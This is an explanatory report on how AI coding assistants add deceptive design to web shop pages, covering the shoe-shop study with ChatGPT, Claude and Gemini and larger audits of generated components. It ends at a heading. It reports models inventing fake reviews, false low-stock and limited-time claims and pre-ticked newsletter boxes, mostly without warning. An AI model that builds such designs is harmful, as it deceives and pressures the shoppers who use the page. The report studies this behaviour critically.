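# Unreviewed AI-written web code and the harms it can carry to consumers

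## How does code written by an AI assistant reach the people who use a website?

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or changes computer code when someone describes what they want. Programmers were the first to use these systems, but people who have never written code now use them too, to build things such as shops, booking forms and sign-up pages that strangers visit and pay through. The page usually looks finished as soon as it appears, which makes it tempting to publish it unchanged. If it contains something that works against visitors, such as a charge that shows up late or a membership that is hard to leave, they may be the first to notice.

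The browser downloads and runs front-end code to produce what a visitor sees on a web page. HTML holds the text, forms and buttons, CSS sets their colours, sizes and positions, and JavaScript handles actions such as opening a pop-up or updating a total. Other code stays on an online shop's server, where it stores orders and handles payments. Mistakes in server code can expose customers' data, which is a different harm from a misleading page, but a careless builder can easily cause both.

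### One word in a checkout form

Suppose a shop's checkout form offers a newsletter. The box can take either of these forms:

```html
<label><input type="checkbox" name="subscribe" value="newsletter"> Email me offers</label>

<label><input type="checkbox" name="subscribe" value="newsletter" checked> Email me offers</label>
```

The only difference is the word "checked" in the second line. It is an HTML attribute, a setting on one element of the page, that makes the browser show the box already ticked when the page loads. A customer who ignores the second box gets the newsletter, while one who ignores the first does not. Customers shown the second box can still refuse, but they have to notice it, work out what it does and untick it while trying to pay for something else.

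If a newsletter box is already ticked when the page loads, the shop cannot tell afterwards whether a subscriber chose the newsletter. MDN's reference page *&lt;input type="checkbox"&gt;*, which uses an unticked newsletter box as an example, explains that the browser sends "subscribe=newsletter" if the box is ticked when the customer submits the form, and sends nothing for the box if it is unticked. The server therefore receives the same value from a customer who wanted the newsletter and a customer who never saw the pre-ticked box, and the shop's mailing list will count both as subscribers.

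The "checked" attribute, which ticks a box by default, can be useful. Ticking "my billing address is the same as my delivery address" in advance saves most people some typing. A reviewer who searches the code for the word "checked" therefore learns little about whether a box is harmful, and still has to ask what the box does and whom the default serves.

### Deceptive design

The ticked newsletter box is a small case of deceptive design, which means an interface that steers, pressures or misleads people into choices that serve the business at their expense. The older name is "dark pattern", which the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. Researchers and regulators have since produced many overlapping lists of these designs, and Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) set out to merge them in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. They took 262 entries from 11 sources, including Brignull's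 website, academic papers and reports by consumer and data protection authorities, and sorted them into three levels, from five general strategies at the top down to particular tricks on the screen.

The table gives each strategy with an example from a web shop. Every example except the newsletter box comes from *Deception at Scale*, a study in which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI models write parts of shop pages and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them.

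| Strategy | What it does | Example in a web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Uses layout, colour, defaults or missing information to favour one choice | The newsletter box is already ticked |
| Forced action | Makes people do something extra before they can carry on | A membership form without a close button appears after the customer adds an item to the cart |
| Social engineering | Plays on social pressure and common biases | A cancellation page dwells on the benefits the member is about to lose |
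| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the decision | Products show high ratings but not the number of reviews behind them |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | The cart has no way to remove an item or lower the quantity |

The strategies overlap more than they appear to in a table. Gray and colleagues classify unhelpful preset choices as "Bad Defaults", a type of interface interference, and one of their examples is a shopper who unknowingly agrees to advertising. The newsletter box fits that category. A box with the same HTML attribute could instead add a paid warranty to the order, which costs the customer money. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how such designs manipulate AI agents that browse the web, lists pre-checked boxes for add-ons under sneaking because they put something in the basket that the customer did not choose.

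More importantly, the definition leaves out intent. For Gray and colleagues, a design counts if it distorts people's ability to make a free and informed choice, whatever the designer intended. A definition that required intent would hardly apply to generated pages, which may have no designer who intended anything. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (2026) proposes an audit that has no results yet. It describes the worry that models trained on a web full of manipulative pages may reproduce the manipulation as if it were standard practice, and that a novice then publishes the page.

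When intent is left out, though, there is no way to tell whether the cart with no remove button is obstruction or something the model left unfinished. The customer is stuck with an unwanted item either way, but the difference matters when reading a percentage of "deceptive" pages, since part of that percentage may be plain bad work.

### How much the person hands over

How likely anyone is to spot the ticked box depends partly on how much of the work the assistant does. It does the least in code completion, where it proposes the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. With a chat assistant, the person describes a checkout form, receives all the code for it and copies it into a project. Agent tools such as Cursor and Claude Code do more, working inside the project to change many files at once and run commands on the computer. PPC Land's *Vibe coding*,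 a trade-press explainer, describes the arrival of this direct access as a move from autocomplete "toward a second engineer".

App builders automate the most. The user describes a web application in plain language, and the service builds a working version and publishes it at a public address. Lin places Framer AI in a group of roughly similar tools for novices, in which the AI generates the page structure, the navigation and all the responses to clicks. Users of these tools may never see any HTML.

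How much control a person keeps depends on the tool's settings as well as its type. PPC Land describes three such settings. Auto-accept applies every proposed change without asking, a planning mode makes the agent write a plan before it changes any file, and permission prompts make it ask before it runs a command or deletes something. One person can therefore approve every edit while another person using the same agent approves none.

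### Vibe coding

In a post on X in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the name "vibe coding" to accepting an assistant's code without reviewing it (reproduced in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). He described talking to an assistant, pasting error messages back to it without comment and letting the code grow beyond what he could readily follow. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. A diff shows which lines a change adds or removes, and reading it is the ordinary way to find out what an assistant has done. Karpathy thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

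Within weeks, people were using the term for more than weekend projects. By March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) was describing it as a way for people who cannot code to make apps and websites. Harkar's IBM explainer, *What is vibe coding?* (2025), calls the term "loosely defined" and applies it to prompting AI tools for code in general, which would cover most professional programming today. A year after his post, in a retrospective reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy recalled that people mostly used the method for fun projects and demos because the models of early 2025 were too weak for much else. He has since proposed "agentic engineering" as the name for the professional version, in which people supervise the agents closely.

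Others have tried to keep the narrow meaning. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about these tools, uses "vibe coding" only for building software without reviewing the code. Uxcel's *Vibe coding* quotes him as saying that when a developer has read, tested and understood everything the model wrote, "that's not vibe coding in my book". Martin Fowler makes the same distinction in *Vibe Coding* (2026). He thinks the method suits disposable software for use by its author or a few people who accept the risks.

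The narrow meaning is the useful one for discussing consumers because it covers only code that nobody has looked at. A public web shop is nearly the opposite of what Fowler has in mind, because its users are strangers who do not know about the risk and have not accepted it.

### What review consists of

Review means that a person examines the code, or the page it produces, before release. Professional teams tend to do this in several steps. Whoever made or prompted the change reads the changed lines. The change then goes into a pull request, a proposal that waits for a check, often by a colleague, before it joins the main project. Automated tests run the program and check that it does what it should. Somebody also opens the page and clicks through it.

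The pre-ticked newsletter box could go unnoticed in most of these checks. An ordinary test would pass because the customer pays and the order arrives. In a diff, the tick is one word, possibly among hundreds of new lines. A colleague reading the pull request might ask why the box starts out ticked. The tick is visible on the page itself, but a builder who has opened the page to see whether the payment button works could miss it.

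Someone building a website alone has no colleague to review the code and often has no tests. If they cannot program, reading the code changes is little help either, so they can only check the site by looking at its pages. They tend to look at the parts they asked for, and may not open a cancellation screen three clicks deep before a customer needs it.

### How much code AI writes

The largest figures come from AI companies describing their own work. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, meaning code added to the main project, in May 2026. Both companies sell coding assistants, and one figure counts new code while the other counts merged code. Both companies also employ many professional engineers, so it would be a mistake to apply their figures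 to small web shops. The figures also don't show how closely anyone read the code.

An independent figure for new websites would be more relevant, but a solid one is hard to find. The number that comes up most often is from a study by Dolezal and colleagues (2026). According to its abstract, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But the researchers were classifying text, which can be AI-written on a hand-built site or written by the owner on a site that an app builder produced.

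The same limit applies to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI*, which reports significant signs of AI authorship in 9% of a sample of web pages from the summer of 2026. That sample mixes new pages with many older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was also 35%, although only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code and those pages are not a random selection. Two different methods produced the same number, which is some reason to trust it as a measure of text.

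HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*, a chapter in a report based on a July 2025 crawl of the web, looks for "AI fingerprints" in websites' source code as well as in their content. These fingerprints can only catch code that still carries some trace of the tool used to write it, so a count based on them would probably be too low, by an unknown amount.

### From request to use

A deceptive design in generated code has to get through five steps before it harms anyone. In the newsletter example, a shop owner asks for a checkout page (request), and the assistant writes the form with the newsletter box already ticked (generation). The owner looks it over and keeps it (acceptance), then puts it online (publication). A customer pays without unticking the box and starts receiving advertisements (use). The harm can be stopped at any of these steps. For example, the owner might untick the box or never launch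 the shop, or the customer might notice the tick. With an app builder, acceptance and publication can be a single click, which removes one chance to stop the harm.

This is why a count of deceptive designs in generated code cannot serve as a count of harmed consumers. Suppose that 56 of every 100 generated components contain a deceptive design, roughly what Chen and colleagues found. If builders fixed half of those and published only half of the rest, 14 would reach the public. The two halves are invented for illustration, but the result depends on them as much as on the measured 56.

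AI assistants differ most from earlier sources of manipulative code in what the merchant asks for. Online shops were running manipulative code written by others long before chatbots. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and found outside suppliers whose plug-ins could show visitors notices of purchases that never took place. One supplier advertised this on a page titled "Fake it till you make it". A merchant who installed such a plug-in had looked for it or at least read the advertisement, whereas a merchant who asks an AI assistant for a checkout page may get manipulative code without having asked for it.

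The steps also differ in how easy they are to study. Researchers can write requests and generate thousands of pages themselves, but to learn about acceptance they have to watch people at work or ask them. Publication is harder still to study, because code generally carries no reliable label of origin. Someone who finds a ticked box in a live shop usually cannot tell whether a marketing department, a plug-in or a language model put it there.

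## What happens when someone asks a chatbot to build a web shop?

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build a page for an invented shoe shop, then ask it twice to change the page to increase sales or newsletter sign-ups. All 20 final pages contained at least one deceptive design, although the requests had not mentioned any. Most participants were happy with the result. The researchers posted a draft in 2024 before publishing the study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

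### The shoe shop

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to know some HTML and JavaScript. Of the 20, 17 rated themselves competent or better at web development, but 15 rated themselves novices or advanced beginners in their knowledge of deceptive design.

Each participant read a brief from a small company that sells well-known brands of sneaker alongside its own shoe, "The Schu". Ten built a product catalogue, and the other ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. The researchers took both scenarios from *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the 2019 crawl of shopping websites. After ChatGPT produced a first version, the catalogue group asked for changes that would make customers more likely to choose The Schu, and the checkout group asked for changes that would bring in more subscribers. Both groups then asked for such changes a second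 time. Everyone handed in all three versions of the page and the full conversation.

Participants had to write the requests in their own words and could not edit the code by hand. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini when someone reached the usage limit. In a pilot, the researchers had seen the same behaviour from both models.

### What counted as a neutral request

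The result would mean little if participants had asked for tricks, so the researchers kept only submissions with "neutral" requests. A neutral request could not mention a design object (such as a button, image or colour), name an operation on one (such as enlarging, highlighting or adding it), or use words like "force" or "prevent". Asking for more people to buy the product meets all three rules, but "make the buy button bigger" would break the first two. The researchers rejected one participant for writing "force users sign up to the newsletter" and another for telling ChatGPT to emphasise a particular benefit.

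Krauß and colleagues rejected 30 of the 50 submissions (21 of the 31 catalogues and 9 of the 19 checkouts). Some were incomplete or looked like the work of bots. Others were screenshots or in the wrong file format, or came from people who had split the conversation over several accounts. The rest broke the neutrality rules. The exclusions probably did not produce the headline result, because the criteria concern what people typed and handed in, not how manipulative the page was. The researchers also report that the rejected submissions contained an even greater variety of deceptive designs.

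The word "neutral" is easier to dispute. The rules limit how participants could ask, but not how strongly they could push for sales or sign-ups. In one accepted request, the participant asked ChatGPT to make people "more tempted to sign up". In another, the participant complained that sales were below expectations and asked for a page that would make customers more likely to buy The Schu. A human designer could take either request as an invitation to put some pressure on customers.

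### From 8 deceptive designs to 101

The researchers compared the first and final (third) versions of each page, using Gray and colleagues' classification of deceptive design into five strategies. Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no deceptive design. The other six contained eight instances, nearly all of which made the shop's own shoe stand out or placed it first. The final versions contained 101 instances (103 in the press report, heise online's *Generated online stores*), or about five per page, with a range of one to nine. Catalogue pages averaged six and checkout pages three.

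One of the two pages that reached nine deceptive designs came from participant 130, who was building a catalogue. His first version had only one, a product banner that moved up and down to catch the eye. By the third version, the page also had reviews and testimonials from nonexistent customers, messages about low stock and high demand, invented discounts and offers about to end. A comparison table set a definite price for The Schu against a vague price range for competing shoes, so shoppers could not really compare them. The researchers counted this table as two deceptive designs, one for the made-up comparison and one for the obstacle to comparing prices. Participant 130 was one of only three people who rated themselves proficient in deceptive design.

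The table lists the nine most common types. The remaining 16 cases in the final versions belong to seven rarer types, including countdown timers and wording that shames people for refusing an offer.

| Deceptive design | What the visitor meets | First versions | Final versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented discount | A price cut that ChatGPT made up | 0 | 18 |
| Visual prominence | One product or form stands out through size, colour or movement | 4 | 17 |
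| Testimonials | Praise from customers who do not exist | 0 | 11 |
| Limited-time message | An offer that will supposedly end soon | 0 | 11 |
| Low stock | A warning that few pairs are left | 0 | 7 |
| High demand | A claim that many other people want the product | 0 | 6 |
| First place positioning | The shop's own shoe at the top of the list | 3 | 6 |
| Forced registration | A sign-up that the visitor must complete to continue | 0 | 5 |
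| Disguised sign-up | A ticked newsletter box tucked into the checkout | 0 | 4 |

Some of these are much worse than others. Shops have always put their own products at the front, and many people would not call that deceptive. Krauß and colleagues added four types to the existing classification, including the invented discount and first-place positioning, and concede that these are arguable. Leaving out discounts, visual prominence and first-place positioning removes 41 of the 101 cases. The remaining 60 still average three per page, and they include the fake customers and false stock warnings, which are hard to defend. At the time, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited generating false online engagement, such as comments and reviews.

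An invented shop has no real reviews or discounts, so ChatGPT could only fill the page with made-up ones, which an owner could replace before launch. But the owner may not realize they are filler, because a fluent five-star review looks finished, unlike the nonsense Latin that web designers traditionally use for missing text.

### Urgency, scarcity and social proof

ChatGPT usually gave frank explanations of its changes. One reply listed "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof" that it had used. Social proof is the tendency to do what other people seem to be doing. Another reply recommended a countdown timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" to create the "fear of missing out" in the paper's title. A third proposed the line "Over 10,000 units sold!" because people often let other people's purchases guide them. The Schu was a fictional product with no sales. In one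 catalogue, ChatGPT also made the competing shoes smaller and less noticeable, and listed this as an improvement.

The researchers sorted the explanations into four groups: pressure, social and psychological effects, perception, and incentives. Every reply that produced a final page used at least three different tactics from these groups, and the average was six. Much of the vocabulary is older than chatbots. *Dark Patterns at Scale* describes a supplier that invited merchants to play on shoppers' fear of missing out by showing which products were "creating a buzz".

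Some of ChatGPT's suggestions, such as free shipping, early access to sales and a money-back guarantee, were ordinary incentives that are honest if the shop provides them. Krauß and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that ChatGPT treated deceptive designs as the only way to reach the shop's goals. But ChatGPT made these promises for a company that had never offered them, so an owner who published such a page without reading it could unknowingly advertise a guarantee.

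The researchers found one caution in the 20 conversations, about a pre-ticked newsletter box. ChatGPT suggested ticking the box in advance and added in brackets that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". This addressed the shop's reputation but didn't mention customers who never chose to subscribe. Three other conversations contained fainter hints. In one, ChatGPT told the participant to adjust the review text to match real customer feedback "if available", and in another it proposed loyalty points "even if imaginary for now". The third contained a general invitation to change the items and prices. The other 16 conversations contained no caution. Jan Gugenheimer, one of the researchers, told heise online that this silence about legal and ethical problems was the worrying part.

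ChatGPT could produce a warning when the request explicitly mentioned deceptive design. After the study, one of the researchers asked it directly for deceptive patterns that nobody had used before. ChatGPT stressed that such techniques are unethical, then described eight of them, including an app that gives the user five seconds to swipe for a free trial and a privacy menu that changes its layout at every login. This was a single conversation, but it suggests that the warning depended more on the term "deceptive patterns" in the request than on how the finished design would affect people.

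### What the participants thought

After finishing the third version, seventeen participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the page. They mostly judged how it looked, whether the code worked and how well ChatGPT had handled the job. One was very satisfied because they did not think anyone could "manipulate the customers further" into signing up. The two dissatisfied participants mentioned a dated look, broken features and design choices they disliked.

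The researchers then asked directly about the morality of the design. Nine participants rated it positively, five were neutral and six were negative, but only four of those six objected to the manipulation. Two of the four disliked the fake reviews and ratings. The third thought that offers flashing around the page made the newsletter very hard to decline, and the fourth called the design good for business but said it created "unneeded urgency".

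Participant 9, who rated himself proficient in deceptive design and an expert in technology ethics, considered it legitimate to favour the shop's own shoe. He also noticed that his page contained fake reviews, but still rated it positively. Since he had seen the problem and accepted it, a warning from ChatGPT might not have changed his mind. Knowledge of deceptive design did not obviously make participants more likely to object. One of the five who rated themselves competent or better in it objected, as did three of the 15 with less knowledge, which is one in five in both groups. These numbers are far too small to settle whether such knowledge helps.

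Seventeen participants said that responsibility for any harm the page caused should fall on the person who wrote the prompts, which in this experiment meant themselves. Two named the shop owner, who had given the instructions. Eight participants had called ChatGPT the creator of the design, so at least five people credited ChatGPT with the design but held themselves responsible for its effects, though this does not settle who would be legally liable.

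These answers show that most participants did not see a page full of false claims as a bad piece of work, though they don't measure how much web developers care about customers. Carissa Véliz, who works on AI ethics at the University of Oxford, drew a strong conclusion in Fast Company Middle East's *ChatGPT was tasked with designing a website*: "We're not even identifying ethical dilemmas". But the participants were doing a paid online task of about 40 minutes, for a shop that would never have a customer. Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to distance themselves from the real world, and that none of the questions involved imagining the page in use.

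### The same requests on two other models

The researchers tested whether the problem was limited to ChatGPT by giving the requests from five of the conversations to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They chose the conversations that had produced the most and the fewest deceptive designs in each group. The table shows the number of deceptive designs in each final page.

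| Source of the requests | ChatGPT (original page) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 130, catalogue | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Participant 116, catalogue | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Participant 115, catalogue | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Participant 26, checkout | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Participant 21, checkout | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 5 |

Claude's pages gained deceptive designs from one version to the next, much as ChatGPT's did. For participant 130, the first version had one deceptive design and the last had six, along with a "40% off" badge that moved whenever the visitor moved the mouse. Claude gave the only explicit warning in the study, about a checkout page for participant 26 that still contained five deceptive designs. After adding what it called "several aggressive tactics" to the page, it advised the user to think about legal compliance, ethics and long-term effects.

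Gemini's low numbers are less reassuring than they look because it sometimes described a change without making it in the code, so the page could not get worse. When the researchers told it to apply its suggestions to participant 115's catalogue, the count rose from zero in the first version to two in the last. Its written advice also resembled ChatGPT's, with recommendations such as a pop-up that appears when a visitor is about to leave.

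The table is a poor basis for ranking the models. Three of the five conversations were chosen because ChatGPT had scored so high in them, and extreme scores are usually partly luck. If the researchers had given ChatGPT the same requests again, its total would probably have fallen too. In the two conversations where ChatGPT had scored lowest, Claude matched it once and exceeded it once. The participants had also written their follow-up requests in response to ChatGPT's pages, so the other models received complaints about pages they had not made. The replay is good evidence that the behaviour was not unique to one company's model, but it shows little beyond that.

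### How far the result reaches

Colin Gray, whose classification the researchers used, told Fast Company Middle East that the study was among the first to provide evidence that generative AI tools "can introduce" deceptive designs. The word "can" is appropriate because 20 pages do not establish how often this happens. Even if the conversations were a random sample of all such requests, 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 86%. But the sample was not random. The researchers wanted to identify the most common types of deceptive design, so they settled for ten usable submissions per group once the same types kept coming up. Chen and colleagues later ran a much larger audit, which is better suited to estimating frequency.

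How the pages were classified also leaves some doubt. Three of the researchers examined them together and discussed disagreements until they reached a decision. This is normal in qualitative work, but it doesn't show how often people working separately would have agreed. They probably would have agreed on fake reviews. Visual prominence is harder to judge, since somebody has to decide when highlighting a product becomes manipulative.

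A bigger gap is that the experiment had no comparison group in which ChatGPT was asked for two rounds of improvements without a sales goal, such as making the page easier to read. Pages tend to fill up as people ask for more, which could by itself explain part of the increase from 8 to 101. The sales goal is the more likely explanation for most of it, because ChatGPT's replies repeatedly tied the new elements to sales and sign-ups, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

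When people asked only for a working catalogue or checkout, most got a first version with nothing deceptive in it. Few shop owners will stop there, though, since a request for more sales is a natural next step.

The experiment also provides little evidence of what would have reached the public. The participants could not delete a fake review by hand, although they could have asked ChatGPT to remove it. A real owner would know that the shop had not sold 10,000 pairs and would risk their reputation if customers found out. But a real owner also profits from designs that increase sales, and so has a reason to keep them that the participants lacked.

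### Computational deceptive designs

Beyond the pages in their study, Krauß and colleagues worry about manipulation that a model creates by itself, possibly while the customer is on the page, which they call "computational deceptive designs". A shop could connect its website to a language model and, for each visitor, send it a request much like the ones in the experiment, along with whatever the shop knows about that person. The model could then show a countdown to someone in a hurry and fake reviews to someone who hesitates over unfamiliar brands. It might also invent new tricks or carry existing ones over to settings such as virtual reality.

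The experiment does not test any of this. Each participant made one page that would look the same to every visitor, and the researchers cite earlier work which found that personalised deceptive designs were rare in practice. The study does support one part of the idea, that a model can turn a business goal into a manipulative interface without a designer working out the steps. As a drastic remedy, the researchers argue that models should have no knowledge of how interfaces steer behaviour, though they admit this would also make models worse at designing pages that are easier to use.

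### Newer models

The makers of all three models in the study have replaced them several times since. Newer models might warn more often or invent fewer customers. They might equally follow a sales goal more thoroughly, given that Gemini 1.5 Flash did well partly because it failed to carry out its own suggestions.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment using 2026 models. Several of the same researchers organised a workshop on the subject at CHI that year, but *The AI Accomplice* (Kosch, Krauß and colleagues, 2026), which announced it, contains no new measurements. Lin has proposed the closest thing to a repeat, an audit that would collect 600 designs from current tools including Cursor, v0.dev and Framer AI. It would compare a plain request, such as one for a subscription upgrade page, with a request for the same kind of page "optimized for conversion and user retention".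 The shoe shop study lacked that comparison, though the audit would not include the repeated requests that took participant 130's page from one deceptive design to nine.

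## How common are deceptive designs in generated code, and why do models produce them?

Measuring how often models add deceptive designs takes many requests, several models and people to check every result, so twenty pages for one invented shoe shop are not enough. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025), Chen, Shen and colleagues had four models write 312 parts of shop pages and found at least one deceptive design in 115 of them, or 37%. The final version of the paper, *Deception at Scale* (2026), reports a larger audit of newer models, in which the figure rose to 55.8%.

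The larger audit is the best evidence so far on how common deceptive designs are in generated code. Its headline number depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count, but some of its underlying findings are more reliable.

### The 2026 audit

Chen and colleagues took 15 common components of online shops from an industry white paper. A component is one part of a page, such as a product list, a cart or a form for cancelling a membership. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 to write each component in HTML and CSS and to explain the design.

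The researchers wrote three versions of each request. In one, they told the model to favour the interests of the business, such as larger orders and returning visitors. In another, they told it to favour the user, with principles such as efficient tasks and clearly visible functions. The third did not mention anyone's interests. They ran each version six times on each model, which gave 1,080 components (4 models × 15 components × 3 versions × 6 repetitions).

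Annotators then labelled the components by hand, using Gray and colleagues' classification. They found at least one deceptive design in 603 components and two or more in 30.6% of the total.

| What varied | Version | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-V3 | 125 of 270 (46.3%) |
| | GPT-4.1 | 151 of 270 (55.9%) |
| | Grok 3 Beta | 163 of 270 (60.4%) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 164 of 270 (60.7%) |
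| Prompt | User interest | 168 of 360 (46.7%) |
| | No interest stated | 189 of 360 (52.5%) |
| | Business interest | 246 of 360 (68.3%) |
| Component | Search panel (lowest) | 4 of 72 (5.6%) |
| | Banner with current deals (highest) | 72 of 72 (100%) |

None of the three versions asked for anything deceptive, but the overall average of 55.8% includes 360 components for which the researchers had pushed the models towards sales. The 52.5% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often models add deceptive designs unprompted.

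The type of component made the biggest difference. After deal banners, the worst were membership sign-ups, membership cancellations and account creation, while order tracking was almost as clean as search. The overall average counts each of the 15 components equally, so it would have been lower for the same models if the list had included more search panels and fewer banners.

The business prompt also raised the number of deceptive designs to 504, from 294 when the prompt stated no interest. The user prompt lowered it only to 263, and the share of affected components fell from 52.5% to 46.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

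The 1,080 components also came from only 45 different requests, and a model's six answers to the same request probably resemble one another. The researchers' significance tests treat every component as an independent observation, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. This probably matters little for the increase under the business prompt, because that increase is large.

### What the annotators counted

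Of the 1,061 deceptive designs in the audit, 226 are cases of "color psychology", meaning colour that prompts the customer to act, such as a vivid buy button. Many designers would call that good practice. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to find flaws in web pages, and they count it as a flaw when every button has the same emphasis. Their example of deceptive emphasis is a prominent "Subscribe" button beside a nearly invisible "No thanks" link. That seems a better standard for deception, because a bright buy button does not by itself make it harder for a customer to decline.

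If colour was the only problem in all 226 cases, excluding them would lower the headline figure to 377 of the 1,080 components, or 34.9%. The real number is probably higher, since many components had more than one deceptive design. But not all of the remaining cases are serious deception either, because they include visual prominence, where one option is larger or more noticeable than another. That can be anything from a buried refusal to a slightly bigger picture.

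Some designs are also labeled deceptive only because of what the model wrote about them. Chen and colleagues report that many deceptive designs became apparent in the models' explanations. For instance, a model might justify a bright button as promoting a "beneficial action" when the action mainly benefits the shop. Customers see the same button regardless of the explanation, so such a label is evidence about the model's priorities but only weak evidence of harm.

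In other cases the explanation is essential. A still image of a membership form doesn't show when the form appears. The form is harmless if it opens when the customer clicks "Join", but not if it blocks the way to the cart. The researchers think this ambiguity may be why forced registration turned up so often in their audit.

The instructions may have inflated the count too. They asked for components that closely resemble real online shops, and if real shops put countdowns above their deals, a faithful imitation will include one. The 2025 instructions also told the models not to use general placeholder text and let them add elements missing from the description. A shop owner who types one sentence into a chatbot gives no such instructions. In the shoe shop experiment, where people wrote their own requests, 14 of the 20 first versions contained nothing deceptive, although those researchers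 also judged by somewhat different rules.

Other choices in the study lowered the count. The components had no JavaScript, so a timer could not restart when it ran out and a pop-up could not react to a customer who was about to leave. A single component also cannot contain a cancellation process that runs over five screens. The researchers saw none of the invented endorsements that filled the shoe shop pages, probably because a single component has little room for them.

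People disagree about what is deceptive. In the 2025 audit, three trained designers labelled every component and the majority decided. One of them doubted at first that a single component could treat groups of customers unequally, until another pointed to discounts that only new or departing customers receive. The team eventually counted eight such components, which offered a discount, such as 10%, for signing up to a newsletter or membership, though most customers would probably consider that a deal. Some components in the 2026 audit also remained controversial after discussion.

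### What survives a stricter definition

The differences between components are the best-supported finding, because the 2025 audit found much the same pattern using other models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash and CodeLlama), a list of 13 components and a different labelling scheme. Deceptive designs appeared in 92% of newsletter sign-ups, 88% of discount offers, 75% of membership sign-ups and 67% of sales banners, but rarely or never in search bars and order tracking. Bright colours may have contributed to the perfect score for deal banners in 2026, but they probably don't explain why deal banners rank near the top.

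The ranking of the models is much more fragile. The table below shows how often each strategy appeared in each model's components.

| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 Beta | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 101 | 122 | 139 | 150 |
| Forced action | 44 | 35 | 55 | 21 |
| Social engineering | 14 | 49 | 35 | 47 |
| Sneaking | 8 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Obstruction | 14 | 1 | 15 | 7 |
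| Total without interface interference | 80 | 97 | 116 | 82 |

The counts add up to 887 rather than 1,061, probably because two designs of the same kind in one component count once here. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most affected components and DeepSeek-V3 the fewest, but the two are nearly equal if interface interference, the category that includes colour and prominence, is left out. Excluding the whole category removes too much, because it also covers hidden information and bad defaults. Still, the ranking depends on how deceptive design is defined, so a buyer choosing a coding assistant should not rely on it.

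The effect of the business prompt falls somewhere in between. It produced 210 more deceptive designs than the neutral prompt, of which 175 were interface interference. The published totals do not show how many of the 175 were merely colourful buttons. Another 31 were social engineering, such as urgency messages, which are harder to excuse. In the 2025 audit, the corresponding rise was only from 36.5% to 40.4% of components, which could easily be chance. The shoe shop experiment is more convincing, even without a comparison group, because ChatGPT added invented customers after repeated requests for more sales.

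The components and the labelling scheme changed along with the models, so the increase from 37% to 55.8% does not prove that newer models behave worse. The first audit also had one fewer source of labels, because its models did not have to explain their designs.

### Are people any better?

*Dark Patterns at Scale*, a 2019 crawl of shopping websites, is the obvious baseline for human designers. It found 1,818 deceptive designs on 1,254 of 11,286 sites (11.1%). The 55.8% figure for models is about five times as high, but the two percentages measure different things.

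On each site, the crawler looked for up to five products, tried to add them to the cart and continued towards the checkout, saving the text it found along the way. Software grouped about 1.3 million distinct pieces of text into 10,277 clusters, which Mathur and colleagues searched for suspicious wording. They left style and colour to future work. In a test on 100 product pages, the crawler reached the checkout from only 66. They therefore call their figure a lower bound. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' annotators could look at each finished component and take into account its colours, its layout and anything missing from it.

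The two percentages also have different denominators, since 11.1% is a share of whole websites and 55.8% is a share of components. A website has many components, any of which could contain a deceptive design. If each component had an independent 55.8% chance of containing one, about 98% of shops with five components would have at least one. Real components are not independent and their risks vary a great deal, so the 98% is only an illustration. The percentage for generated shops would probably be higher than 55.8% if researchers counted whole sites, and much lower if they searched only for suspicious text. There is no sound way to convert one figure into the other.

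Unlike the audits, the crawl could detect some false claims. The researchers checked sites with countdowns and other changing messages every four hours for five days, and found 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites. A generated component isn't connected to a real shop, so nobody can check whether a sale it advertises really ends tonight.

Comparing the types of deceptive design is more useful, but it requires care. Chen and colleagues conclude that models use interface interference and forced action more than human designers do, and social engineering less. Much of that difference probably comes from the crawl's method. About 82% of its finds were written claims about low stock, expiring offers or other shoppers. It found only 25 cases of visual interference, but a text search tends to miss a faint "No thanks" link and will not detect a missing close button.

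The comparison shows that models and people use the same kinds of tricks. Countdowns, vague limited-time offers and preselected expensive options appeared both in real shops in 2019 and in the components of the 2025 audit. Text-based surveys of live shops are easy to run on a large scale, but the comparison also suggests that they will miss much of what the annotators found.

### Copying real shops

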